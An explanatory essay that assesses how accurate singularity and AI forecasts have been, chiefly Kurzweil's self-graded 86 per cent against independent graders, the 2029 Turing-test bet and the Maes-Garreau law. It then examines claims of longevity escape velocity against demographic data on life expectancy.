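Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement, an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI and that this speeds up its work, but writes, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." It adds that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

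Full automation of research would not be enough for a runaway either, because each improvement could still be harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate by itself while people still did part of the work, if AI made them productive enough. For that reason, Cunningham and his colleagues avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and try to measure the strength of the feedback.

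In the July note, Cunningham and Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They listed several bottlenecks that might make an acceleration fizzle out, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The companies hold much of the missing data. They could publish how much of their research budget they spend on running AI, how fast their algorithms are improving, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They could also randomly assign more researchers to some teams and more computing power to others, then compare the teams' progress.

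## How accurate have singularity forecasts been?

The forecasters who expected superhuman machines in the twentieth century were wrong, and most other singularity dates have not arrived yet. Kurzweil has the fullest record to judge, because he published more than a hundred predictions for 2009 along with his long-range dates. He puts his accuracy at 86 per cent, while independent graders have put it between 7 and 42 per cent.

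### Forecasts whose dates have passed

Several of Good's forecasts were wrong. No machine was designing better machines by itself in 1978, and no ultraintelligent machine existed by the end of the century, or by 2004, the latest date his 1970 forecast allowed. He clearly underestimated the difficulty, but his errors don't show that such a machine is impossible. They count only mildly against his judgement, because in 1965 he claimed no more than that one was "more probable than not" to be built by the end of the century.

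In 1950, Turing predicted that machines would fool about 30 per cent of judges in his test by 2000, and this forecast failed too. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, of which 15 had already failed. The dates of the other 80 were still in the future, so those predictions could not yet be judged.

Moravec's 1988 forecast about supercomputers is harder to grade because the result depends on how much computation a brain needs. *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) describes a planned 20-petaflop machine (20 million billion operations a second) as nearly eight times as fast as the best one then running. The best machine of late 2010 therefore managed about 2.5 petaflops, a quarter of the 10^16 calculations per second that Kurzweil thinks a brain needs. But Moravec was right by his own estimate for the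 brain, which was about 10^13.

Vinge's 25-year window for the arrival of superhuman intelligence runs to the end of 2030. He also predicted that the "technological means" to create it would exist by 2023. That date has passed, but nobody can tell whether he was right, because the means might exist before anyone uses them. He named a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s as an early sign that his forecast was failing. Hardware did not level off, but that tested only the hardware part of the forecast. If superhuman intelligence arrives before 2031, he will have been right about the date, but one success with such a wide window is weak evidence of foresight.

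### How Kurzweil reached 86 per cent

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In a 2010 essay, he graded the 147 predictions he found in the chapter on 2009.

| Kurzweil's grade | Predictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The 86 per cent is the sum of the first two rows. Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected it to within a few years. Twelve of his 127 successes were therefore partly new forecasts.

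Kurzweil defends counting late predictions as essentially correct by pointing out that he made his predictions by decade, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He gives the example of a film he made, in which an AI fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. If that happened, he would lose a bet on 2029, but he argues that his vision of the future would still have been essentially correct. This is a reasonable way to compare him with someone who says "never", but a poor way to test a forecaster whose main claim is that he can predict when things will happen. He also sets no limit on how late a prediction can be and still count.

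The number of predictions also depends on how Kurzweil divides the text. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov suggested that seven of the predictions for 2009 looked wrong. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a score of 94 per cent. By October he was counting 147 predictions in the same book, and his score had dropped to 86 per cent.

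Other futurists also score well when they grade their own forecasts. The blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy* grades forecasts for 2025 that its author helped make in the 1990s, and rates 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct. The total of 88 per cent is close to Kurzweil's and relies on the same lenient middle category.

### What other graders found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, first graded ten randomly chosen predictions from Kurzweil's chapter on 2009. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and couldn't classify the last. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he then divided the chapter into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who graded statements as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Of their marks, 42 per cent were true or weakly true and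 46 per cent were false or weakly false. For a second group, recruited through a volunteering site called Youtopia, the figures were 30 per cent and 57 per cent.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 volunteers returned grades. About 24 per cent of their grades were "true" or "weakly true", and just over half were plainly false. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike remote presence, which they judged false.

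The programmer Dan Luu graded Kurzweil's predictions more strictly in *futurist predictions*. Luu used Wikipedia's list of them as it stood when Peter Diamandis, Kurzweil's co-founder at Singularity University, cited it in support of the 86 per cent figure. Luu marked each prediction as right or wrong exactly as written, and found 4 out of 59 right. Counting three arguable cases as right made it 7 out of 62.

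The science journalist John Rennie gave no score in his IEEE Spectrum article. He thought that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lacked originality, and that most of his other predictions had so many loopholes that nobody could prove them wrong. For example, Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small that people would wear them. If smartphones count as fulfilling that prediction, it had already come true when he made it, since some of his audience probably had smartphones in their pockets.

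| Grader | Predictions | People grading | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 1 | Five categories | 94% correct or essentially correct |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 1 | Four categories | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 9 | Five points | 42% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same chapter | A separate online group | Five points | 30% true or weakly true |
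| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 34 | Five points | 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 1 | Right or wrong as written | 7% right |
| Rennie | A selection, mostly for 2009 and 2010 | 1 | None | No percentage |

These percentages are not directly comparable. Wikipedia's editors probably picked Kurzweil's more striking predictions, which were also riskier, so Luu's sample was harder than Armstrong's. Only one of Armstrong's first volunteers graded all 172 statements.

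Luu also objected to the way Armstrong added up the marks for 2019, because some volunteers had skipped statements. Luu instead averaged the marks for each statement, and only 3 of the 105 came out as "true" and 32 as "false". But averaging pushes statements towards the middle when graders disagree, so a statement comes out as true only if nearly all of them agree. By this method, the share of true statements falls from 12 to 3 per cent and the share of false ones from about 52 to 30 per cent.

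Readers of Armstrong's post suggested that some volunteers might not have known what technology was already on sale. One reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and checking whether they changed their marks. This would have separated errors of fact from disagreements about wording, but the published grading did not include it.

### Three predictions, read two ways

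Kurzweil's score depends a great deal on how graders read his words.

| Prediction for 2009 | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies | False. Few people had more than a phone linked to an earpiece | Nearly true, counting every device within reach and every processor inside it |
| Most portable computers do not have keyboards | False. Laptops had keyboards | True, counting phones, cameras and music players |
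| A top supercomputer performs 20 petaflops | False. The fastest machine managed about 2.5 even a year later | Nearly true. IBM planned to start running one in 2012 |

A strict grader gives Kurzweil none of the three, while a generous one gives him all of them.

To reach a dozen computers, Kurzweil imagined someone sitting at a desk and counted the phone, camera, music player and headset in the person's pockets, plus the notebook and printer on the desk. He added that many of these devices contained more than one computer, and that new chips had several processors each. By this method, replacing one chip with a newer model can add several computers to the total.

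His defence of the keyboard prediction is weaker. He compared the laptops of the 1990s, which all had keyboards, with the cameras and music players of 2009. But his original passage, which he also quoted, described devices that could make phone calls and access the Web. Most cameras and music players of 2009 could do neither. If graders ignore that passage and count any portable device with a chip, the prediction may already have been true in 1999.

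The supercomputer prediction is the most useful of the three because it includes a number. The fastest machine fell short by a factor of eight, or three doublings, and IBM's schedule implied a delay of about three years. A ten-year forecast that comes true after thirteen years is fairly accurate. But if Kurzweil's thirty-year forecast for 2029 were delayed in the same proportion, it would come true in 2038.

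### Scoring a forecaster fairly

A forecaster's hit rate means little unless people know how hard the predictions were. Luu gives the example of the economist Bryan Caplan, who reports winning all 23 of his public bets. Caplan mostly bets against people who have made extreme claims, a strategy that tends to win bets but is poorly suited to foreseeing a big change. According to Luu, Kurzweil's correct predictions also tended to be cautious, such as the prediction that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019. Luu argues that these shouldn't earn Kurzweil credit for boldness when his bold predictions failed.

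Splitting a prediction into parts can also raise the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50 per cent even though he was wrong about intelligent roads, the only interesting part of the forecast.

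Some predictions also succeed or fail together. Another reader pointed out that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance at one-minute intervals. If the trend held, nearly all of them would come true, but the forecaster would have been right about only one thing, the trend itself.

Stated probabilities solve part of the problem, because they show which predictions a forecaster was sure about. Suppose a book makes 20 predictions, and well-informed readers at the time give ten of them a 95 per cent chance each and the other ten a 10 per cent chance each. All ten likely predictions and two of the unlikely ones come true, so the hit rate is 60 per cent. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

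| Forecaster | Probability for easy predictions | Probability for hard predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident author | 90% | 90% | 0.330 |
| Well-informed readers | 95% | 10% | 0.086 |
| Cautious author | 95% | 20% | 0.081 |

Although both authors made the same predictions and had the same hit rate, the confident one did much worse than the readers and the cautious one did slightly better. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions for 2009, so nobody can tell which author he resembles.

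The readers in this example provide a baseline for what a sensible person could have forecast without any special theory. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent accuracy was much better than chance. He was right, but chance is a low standard because nearly all randomly generated statements about the future are false. A better test would ask non-experts in advance which of a futurist's predictions they agree with. One of Armstrong's readers had done something similar in high school, when he noted in the margins of Kurzweil's book which predictions he believed, and he offered to look for his copy.

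Rennie pointed out that one of Kurzweil's best-known successes had a precedent in France. In 1990 Kurzweil predicted that portable computers would give people access to worldwide networks of libraries and information. About two million people used the internet that year, and 124 million did in 2000. But people in France had used the state's Minitel terminals through the 1980s to buy train tickets and exchange messages, and nearly three million terminals were in use by 1987. Someone who merely expected other countries to follow France would have made much the same forecast.

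### What Kurzweil got right

Kurzweil still deserves credit for several predictions. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. He also predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use in 2019. He was wrong about genetic algorithms, but one of Armstrong's readers thought most people in 1999 would have dismissed the whole prediction. The same reader noted that speech recognition and translation had become good enough to match Kurzweil's descriptions only a few years before 2019, through methods that nobody could have extrapolated from 1990s software.

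This reader thought that Kurzweil generally did better on software than on hardware and biology. Kurzweil expected carbon nanotubes to replace silicon chips by 2019, but they had not come close. This is surprising because his theory rests on hardware trends. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs new insights, and they expect people to forecast grind much better. A general trend in computing power is grind, but a forecaster can't infer from it which material will sustain the trend or how soon people will buy the products.

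Some of Kurzweil's admirers suggest that he is usually right but about ten years early. Others think that everything takes twice as long as he expects. A 1999 prediction for 2029 would come true in 2039 under the first rule and in 2059 under the second. His predictions for 2019 scored lower than those for 2009, but this doesn't show which rule is right, because both are consistent with misses increasing at first.

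### Where the 2029 forecast stands

In 2002 Kurzweil bet money on one version of his 2029 forecast. He and Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, staked $20,000 for charity on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Each of three judges holds a two-hour text conversation with a computer and with each of three people. The computer and the people may lie about themselves.

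The computer has to pass two tests:

1. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
2. Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The second test is demanding because even if no judge could tell the machine from a person, the rankings would be random, and the machine would have only a somewhat better than even chance of passing. A session includes at least three rounds, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to win. A committee will decide such details, with one member from each side and one neutral member.

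These conditions are much stricter than those of most experiments called Turing tests. In 2014 the developers of the chatbot Eugene Goostman claimed that it had passed, but Kurzweil did not say he had won the bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he was unimpressed, published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

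Language models have since done far better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was human. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a particular persona. That far exceeds the rate Turing expected by 2000, but each interview in the bet lasts two hours. In that time, judges who know how language models fail can test memory, consistency and reasoning in ways that are hard to fit into five minutes.

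Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, the 525 participants gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning. On a related question about a long, adversarial Turing test with well-informed judges, their central estimate was May 2029. The AI researchers in the two surveys that Thorstad cites did not expect an even chance of human-level AI until 2050 or later. Those surveys asked about a broader ability than conversation, so the Metaculus forecasts don't show that the researchers were wrong. Many people thought Kurzweil's date was absurd when he chose it, but forecasters who have seen today's systems now find it plausible.

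Winning the bet would not confirm Kurzweil's stronger claim for 2029, that AI will do everything a person can, or his theory that scientists would build such AI by reverse-engineering the brain. Luu gave futurists credit for predictions that came true in a different way than they had described, but noted that a strict reading would count these as false. The strict reading seems too harsh for a bet about a date, but it is fair when someone uses the date as evidence for a theory.

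### Do forecasters expect to live just long enough?

Critics often suspect that people forecast a singularity for shortly before their own deaths because they hope it will save them. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, a writer and former editor of *Wired*, stated this suspicion as a law, which he named after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The Maes-Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while its author is still alive, which Kelly set at one year before the end of the author's life expectancy. The law holds that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall on or before that date. Kelly admitted that he had not checked many predictions.

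The original evidence came from Maes, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers and compared each date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. The two years reportedly matched in every case. However, AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* explains that the story reached the public third-hand and that nobody kept the data.

Kelly's law, as worded, is also a weak test for wishful thinking. A thirty-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits the law, but has no special reason to prefer that date to one ten years later. Dates clustered just before the forecasters' expected deaths would be stronger evidence of wishful thinking.

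Armstrong and Sotala tested this stronger version on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy. Twelve, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the author's expected death. If the predicted dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17 per cent would fall in that range, so there is little sign of bunching.

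AI Impacts checked the law another way. If everyone expected AI to arrive at the end of their own life, older people would expect a much shorter wait, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In an edited version of the same data, the correlation was −0.017, practically zero.

Both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anyone's life. AI Impacts points out that the law could still hold for predictions of mind uploading or a singularity, where the forecaster has more at stake. The forecasts in this history give mixed support. Good, born in 1916, would have been 84 at the end of the century, which fits the law well. Solomonoff, born in 1926, chose 2036, when he would have been 110. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 97 in 2045 and will probably need some of the medical progress he predicts to live that long.

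### Always about twenty years away

The data gave more support to a second suspicion, that forecasters tend to choose dates about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of 95 predictions gave a date between 16 and 25 years after they were made. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, which suggests that later forecasters were repeating an old mistake. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work seem important now without risking embarrassment until late in their career.

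The paper's best-known result, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, was an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it to a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, but Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read it as a record of who was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

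Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecasters' actual fields, this time counting those between 10 and 25 years ahead. They made up 54 per cent of the predictions by people working specifically on AGI, 47 per cent of futurists', 27 per cent of other AI researchers' and 13 per cent of everyone else's. The predictions still cluster, but most strongly among AGI specialists and futurists, and the samples are small.

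The cluster may also reflect who chooses to speak. Someone who thinks AI is a century away has less reason to announce a date, and journalists have less reason to print it. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who make public statements about AI predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. In the 1970s, while several well-known researchers were promising human-level AI soon, most computer scientists surveyed by Donald Michie did not expect it by 2014.

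Whatever its cause, the pattern gives little reason to trust a new date about twenty years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala argue that experts develop good judgement when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, but forecasters of human-level AI may wait decades for feedback. Unlike many of the others, Kurzweil has kept his date, 2029. It was thirty years away when he published his 1999 book and is now about three years away, so he may get feedback soon.

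## Will medicine soon add more than a year of life for every year that passes?

Kurzweil expects medicine to keep him alive until 2045. He predicts that by the early 2030s, medical progress will give careful people at least one extra year of life for every year they live. Progress so far has been much slower. In the 2010s, life expectancy in the longest-lived parts of Western Europe rose each year by about a fifth of a year for men and an eighth of a year for women.

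### The arithmetic of escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medical progress adds at least one year to remaining life expectancy every calendar year. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of additional years that people of a given age will live. It differs from life expectancy at birth, which rises when fewer babies die, even though this doesn't extend the life of someone who is already 60.

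Suppose that 60-year-olds have 24 years left on average. Each year uses up one of them, and medicine gives back g years. After t years, the time left is

24 − (1 − g)·t

| Gain per year (g) | Left at 60 | Left at 70 | Left at 80 | Age when none is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 14 | 4 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 24 | 19 | 14 | 108 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 | never |

If 60-year-olds have an average of 24 years left, and medicine adds g years to their life expectancy every year, they will live another 24/(1 − g) years on average. Small gains therefore make little difference, but with a gain of 0.9 the average person would live to 300, and as the gain approaches 1 the formula sets no limit on lifespan.

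This calculation slightly overstates the gain needed. The average of 24 years includes people who die soon, so the remaining life expectancy of those who survive the year falls by less than a year. If 1 per cent of 60-year-olds die within a year, the survivors have about 23.2 years left at 61, even without medical progress. A gain of about nine months would therefore keep the figure at 24.

Aubrey de Grey, a British theorist of ageing, stated the condition in terms of death rates. As de Grey (2004) explained in *Escape Velocity*, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age in the range where most people die. If medicine also cuts the risk at every age by a share r each year, a person's own risk after t years is

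m(t) = m(0)·e^((0.1 − r)·t)

When r is 0.02, the person's risk of death doubles about every nine years instead of every seven. When r is 0.1, the risk stays constant, and when r is larger, the risk falls as the person gets older. De Grey called this threshold "actuarial escape velocity", and he coined "longevity escape velocity" in the same year, according to The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025).

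Nobody would become immortal at this speed. If the risk of death for 60-year-olds stayed at 1 per cent a year, half of them would still die within 69 years. *Where Does the 5000 Year Life Span Figure Come From?* (2004), a post on the life-extension website Fight Aging!, compares ageless people to radioactive atoms. If their half-life were 500 years, a person of any age would have an even chance of living another 500 years and one chance in four of living another 1,000. Accidents, violence and new diseases would still kill people, and a person's risk would start rising again if research stalled.

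### Repairs and bridges

De Grey argued that the first treatments would not have to be very good, because a 30 per cent increase in healthy lifespan would give the first patients about twenty more years, during which researchers could develop better treatments. He compared ageing to falling off a cliff with a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless it has enough thrust to carry the person upwards. People who got the first treatments just in time might live 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, while slightly younger people might never become frail. If death rates fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, he thought, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

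To get there, de Grey proposed repairing the damage of ageing instead of slowing its build-up. He sorted the damage into seven categories, such as lost cells, mutations in mitochondria and waste that collects inside cells, and matched each with a therapy he considered foreseeable. This approach could work without fully explaining how the body causes the damage. But it probably needs all seven therapies, because any damage left unrepaired would keep accumulating. In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (de Grey, 2007), he expected complete control of ageing to take centuries, but thought that people would reach escape velocity within a few decades, once treatments could give the middle-aged 30 extra years of youthful life.

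Kurzweil describes a series of "bridges", each of which keeps people alive until the next is ready. He sets them out in *Ray Kurzweil explains how AI makes radical life extension possible* (2024), an extract from his 2024 book:

- diet, supplements and a healthy way of life, which only delay disease;
- biotechnology combined with AI, which he expects to defeat degenerative diseases during the 2020s;
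- nanorobots that repair individual cells, in the 2030s;
- digital back-ups of the mind, in the 2040s.

The dates are hard to reconcile. In *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), another extract from the book, he expects "the most diligent and informed people" to reach escape velocity by around 2030, before the nanorobots arrive. He also writes that the discoveries of the 2020s will not cure ageing, but will keep many people alive until the nanorobots are ready. Unless those discoveries alone add a year of life expectancy per year, people can reach escape velocity by 2030 only if their life expectancy already includes the effect of treatments that nobody has built.

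### Twenty years of dates

Kurzweil has been predicting escape velocity for about twenty years. In *Reprogramming Biology*, which he wrote for Scientific American in about 2006, he expected it "within 15 years". A press profile from about 2013, quoted in Fight Aging!'s *A Look at Some of Ray Kurzweil's Predictions on Longevity*, also put it 15 years away. A few years later he told *Playboy* that it would come around 2029, according to Business Insider. He gave the same date at the South by Southwest festival in 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. That June, in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave a range of 2029 to 2035. He has since settled on roughly 2032, in a lecture covered in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) and in a forecast that Ynet reported in 2026.

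De Grey began more cautiously, writing in 2004 that effective treatments for people were probably at least 25 years away and might take 100. *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006), a paper for a 2005 conference, suggested that researchers might need as little as a decade to develop the treatments in mice and perhaps only a couple of decades more to adapt them for people. By March 2024 he expected the first treatments that add a few decades of healthy life to arrive in 12 to 15 years, according to Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024).

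| Stated | Forecaster | Date given or implied | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | De Grey (first treatments) | 2029 or later | 25 to 100 |
| 2005 | De Grey (treatments for people) | About 2035 | About 30 |
| About 2006 | Kurzweil | By 2021 | 15 |
| 2007 | De Grey | "Within only a few decades" | No figure |
| About 2013 | Kurzweil | About 2028 | 15 |
| About 2016 | Kurzweil | About 2029 | 13 |
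| Early 2024 | Kurzweil | 2029 | 5 |
| March 2024 | De Grey (first treatments) | 2036 to 2039 | 12 to 15 |
| June 2024 | Kurzweil | 2029 to 2035; "around 2030" in his book | 5 to 11 |
| 2025 | Kurzweil | Roughly 2032 | 7 |
| 2026 | Kurzweil | Around 2032 | 6 |

Over two decades, Kurzweil's predicted wait fell from fifteen years to six, so his predicted date is now eleven years later. If the wait keeps shrinking at that rate, it will end in about 2039. Most of the delay in his date came early, and the date has moved by only about three years since 2016. He also missed a forecast about himself. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that in 2009 he expected technology to restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

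De Grey's date for people has moved by only a few years since 2005, but his date for mice has moved much further. His milestone, "robust mouse rejuvenation", is to triple the remaining life of mice that have lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan. A mouse that would have died at three years old would start treatment at two and live to five. In 2004 he gave this a high probability within ten years. In 2025 he thought it was three years away, according to *Aubrey de Grey* (Ottsjö, 2025). The gap he expects between success in mice and success in people has therefore shrunk from about two decades to about one.

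De Grey's 2004 forecast depended on focused funding of perhaps $100 million a year, so the missed date does not prove him wrong. But this condition makes the forecast hard to test, because outsiders can't easily tell a shortage of money from a mistake about the biology. De Grey is more open about his uncertainty than Kurzweil. He told The Good Men Project that there is at least a 10 per cent chance of not reaching escape velocity for 100 years. Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* reports that de Grey puts the odds of reaching it by the mid-to-late 2030s at about even, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050.

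### How fast are people gaining years?

The best-known optimistic finding in demography comes from Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel, who in 2002 plotted female life expectancy in each year's record-holding country. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) quotes their result, a rise "for 160 years at a steady pace of 3 months per year". Kurzweil cited the 2002 paper in his Scientific American article, but its main finding gives little support to his theory. Three months per year is a quarter of escape velocity, and the pace stayed the same while medicine advanced from better sanitation to antibiotics and heart surgery.

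S. Jay Olshansky, an American researcher on ageing, has long argued that the rise in life expectancy must slow. He and his colleagues examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy in 2019 and found that gains had slowed considerably since 1990. They estimated that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men would live to 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*. In 2024 they concluded that radical life extension was implausible this century, even though they counted a gain of only about 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year as radical.

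Both studies used period life expectancy, which demographers calculate by assuming that people face one year's death rates throughout their lives. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a particular year. It reflects the death rates people actually face as they age, but demographers have to forecast those rates for people who are still alive. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) used six forecasting methods for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

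Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the country where it was highest rose by 0.46 years from one birth year to the next. For those born later, six forecasting methods predict gains of only 0.22 to 0.29 years. At the old pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, but the forecasts put the average below 100 for every birth year through 2000.

Andrade and colleagues checked whether their methods were too pessimistic. They tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans are already largely known. Some methods predicted too little progress, but in the leading countries the errors were 13 to 79 per cent as large as the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend. The researchers then doubled the predicted fall in death rates. In Switzerland this raised the forecast gain from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below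 the earlier pace.

This slowdown has less to do with escape velocity than it seems, because in Switzerland 54 per cent of it comes from children under five, among whom few deaths are left to prevent. Falling death rates above age 60 added 0.11 years to life expectancy per birth year for the earlier group and are forecast to add 0.09 for the later group. The study therefore shows that progress against old age was slow even when life expectancy was rising fastest, not that this progress is collapsing.

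Bonnet and colleagues found some reason for optimism in a study of 450 regions of Western Europe. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, average yearly gains in life expectancy fell from 101 to 65 days for men and from 72 to 40 days for women. In the tenth of regions with the highest life expectancy, the fall was smaller, from 90 to 77 days for men and from 60 to 44 for women. They linked the overall slowdown to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which increased in large areas of Germany and France. People who die at those ages are well short of any biological limit, so the other regions could probably catch up with the leaders. But even then, life expectancy would rise by far less than a year per year.

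Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more hopeful in a 2024 essay. He suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten, and that human lifespans might double to about 150. He considered this "on trend" because life expectancy had almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 years to 75. But much of that gain came from saving children, and rich countries can't repeat it. A second doubling would have to come almost entirely from old people living longer, and their life expectancy has risen much more slowly.

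### Where could "four months" come from?

Kurzweil told Science Friday that people now get back about four months for each year they live. He gave no source, but several published figures can be compared with his.

Hum, Verguet and colleagues (2015), in *Are Global and Regional Improvements in Life Expectancy and in Child, Adult*, estimated gains across 166 countries between 1950 and 2010. The table compares their result with the others, including two from Kurzweil's own book.

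| Life expectancy at birth | Gain per calendar year |
|---|---|
| United States, 1880 to 1900 (Kurzweil) | 6 months |
| 166 countries, 1950 to 2010 (Hum and colleagues) | Fell from 5.9 to 4.0 months |
| Women in the record-holding country, 160 years (Oeppen and Vaupel) | 3 months |
| Longest-lived regions of Western Europe, 2010s (Bonnet and colleagues) | 2.5 months for men, 1.4 for women |
| United States, 1980 to 2000 (Kurzweil) | 1.2 months |

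The worldwide estimate matches his figure, but it was falling, and it includes poor countries where many more children were surviving. The cohort gain of 0.46 years, about five and a half months, could support an even higher claim, but it describes people born before 1939. All these figures measure life expectancy at birth. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* reports that this rose in the United States from 49.2 years in 1900 to 77.9 in 2007, or about three months a year, but it describes gains from age 65 onwards as "quite slow and probably getting slower".

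Even if the current gain is four months of life per year, it would have to triple in five to eleven years to meet Kurzweil's 2024 forecast. If the gain is closer to 1.2 months, it would have to grow tenfold.

Kurzweil expects life expectancy to grow this fast because he thinks medicine is becoming an information technology. His best example is the cost of reading a human genome, which halved about seventeen times between 2003 and 2023, from about $50 million to $399. But Bonnet and colleagues note that American life expectancy stagnated during the 2010s, so cheaper information about the body has not yet produced comparable gains.

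### A treatment that does not yet exist

Supporters reply that past trends can't show how well a new kind of medicine will work. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* (2024) argues that doctors have so far treated the diseases of old age one at a time and made only marginal gains, and that researchers who target the causes of ageing should eventually do much better.

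Olshansky accepts part of this. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that he and his colleagues wrote that further radical life extension "remains implausible" unless new technologies address ageing itself. He has also compared life extension to the mile record, which fell from five minutes to three minutes 43 seconds in about 150 years, though nobody expects a runner to reach one minute. Peter Ottsjö, a supporter of life extension who quotes the comparison in *Here we go again*, calls it a non sequitur. The comparison is a fair warning against extending a trend, but it assumes that the body's limits stay fixed, and a treatment that repaired ageing would change them.

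The supporters' reply is sound, but it only removes an objection and gives no reason to expect the new treatments by 2032 rather than 2132. Kurzweil can't rely on it fully, since his own forecast starts from the months of life that medicine supposedly gives back each year today.

### What treatments have achieved

Researchers have lengthened animals' lives in several ways. Silencing one gene in the insulin pathway nearly doubled the lifespan of worms, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*. The essay also lists removing senescent cells, which have stopped working and give off inflammatory signals. Kurzweil cited a strain of mice that lacked an insulin-receptor gene in their fat cells. They ate a lot, stayed thin and lived almost 20 per cent longer.

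De Grey himself argued against scaling up such results in proportion to lifespan, because eating less, or taking drugs that imitate its effects, would probably add little more time to a long-lived animal's life than to a short-lived one's. A 20 per cent gain is about seven months for a mouse that would live three years and sixteen years for a person who would live to 80, but his argument implies that the person should expect something closer to seven months.

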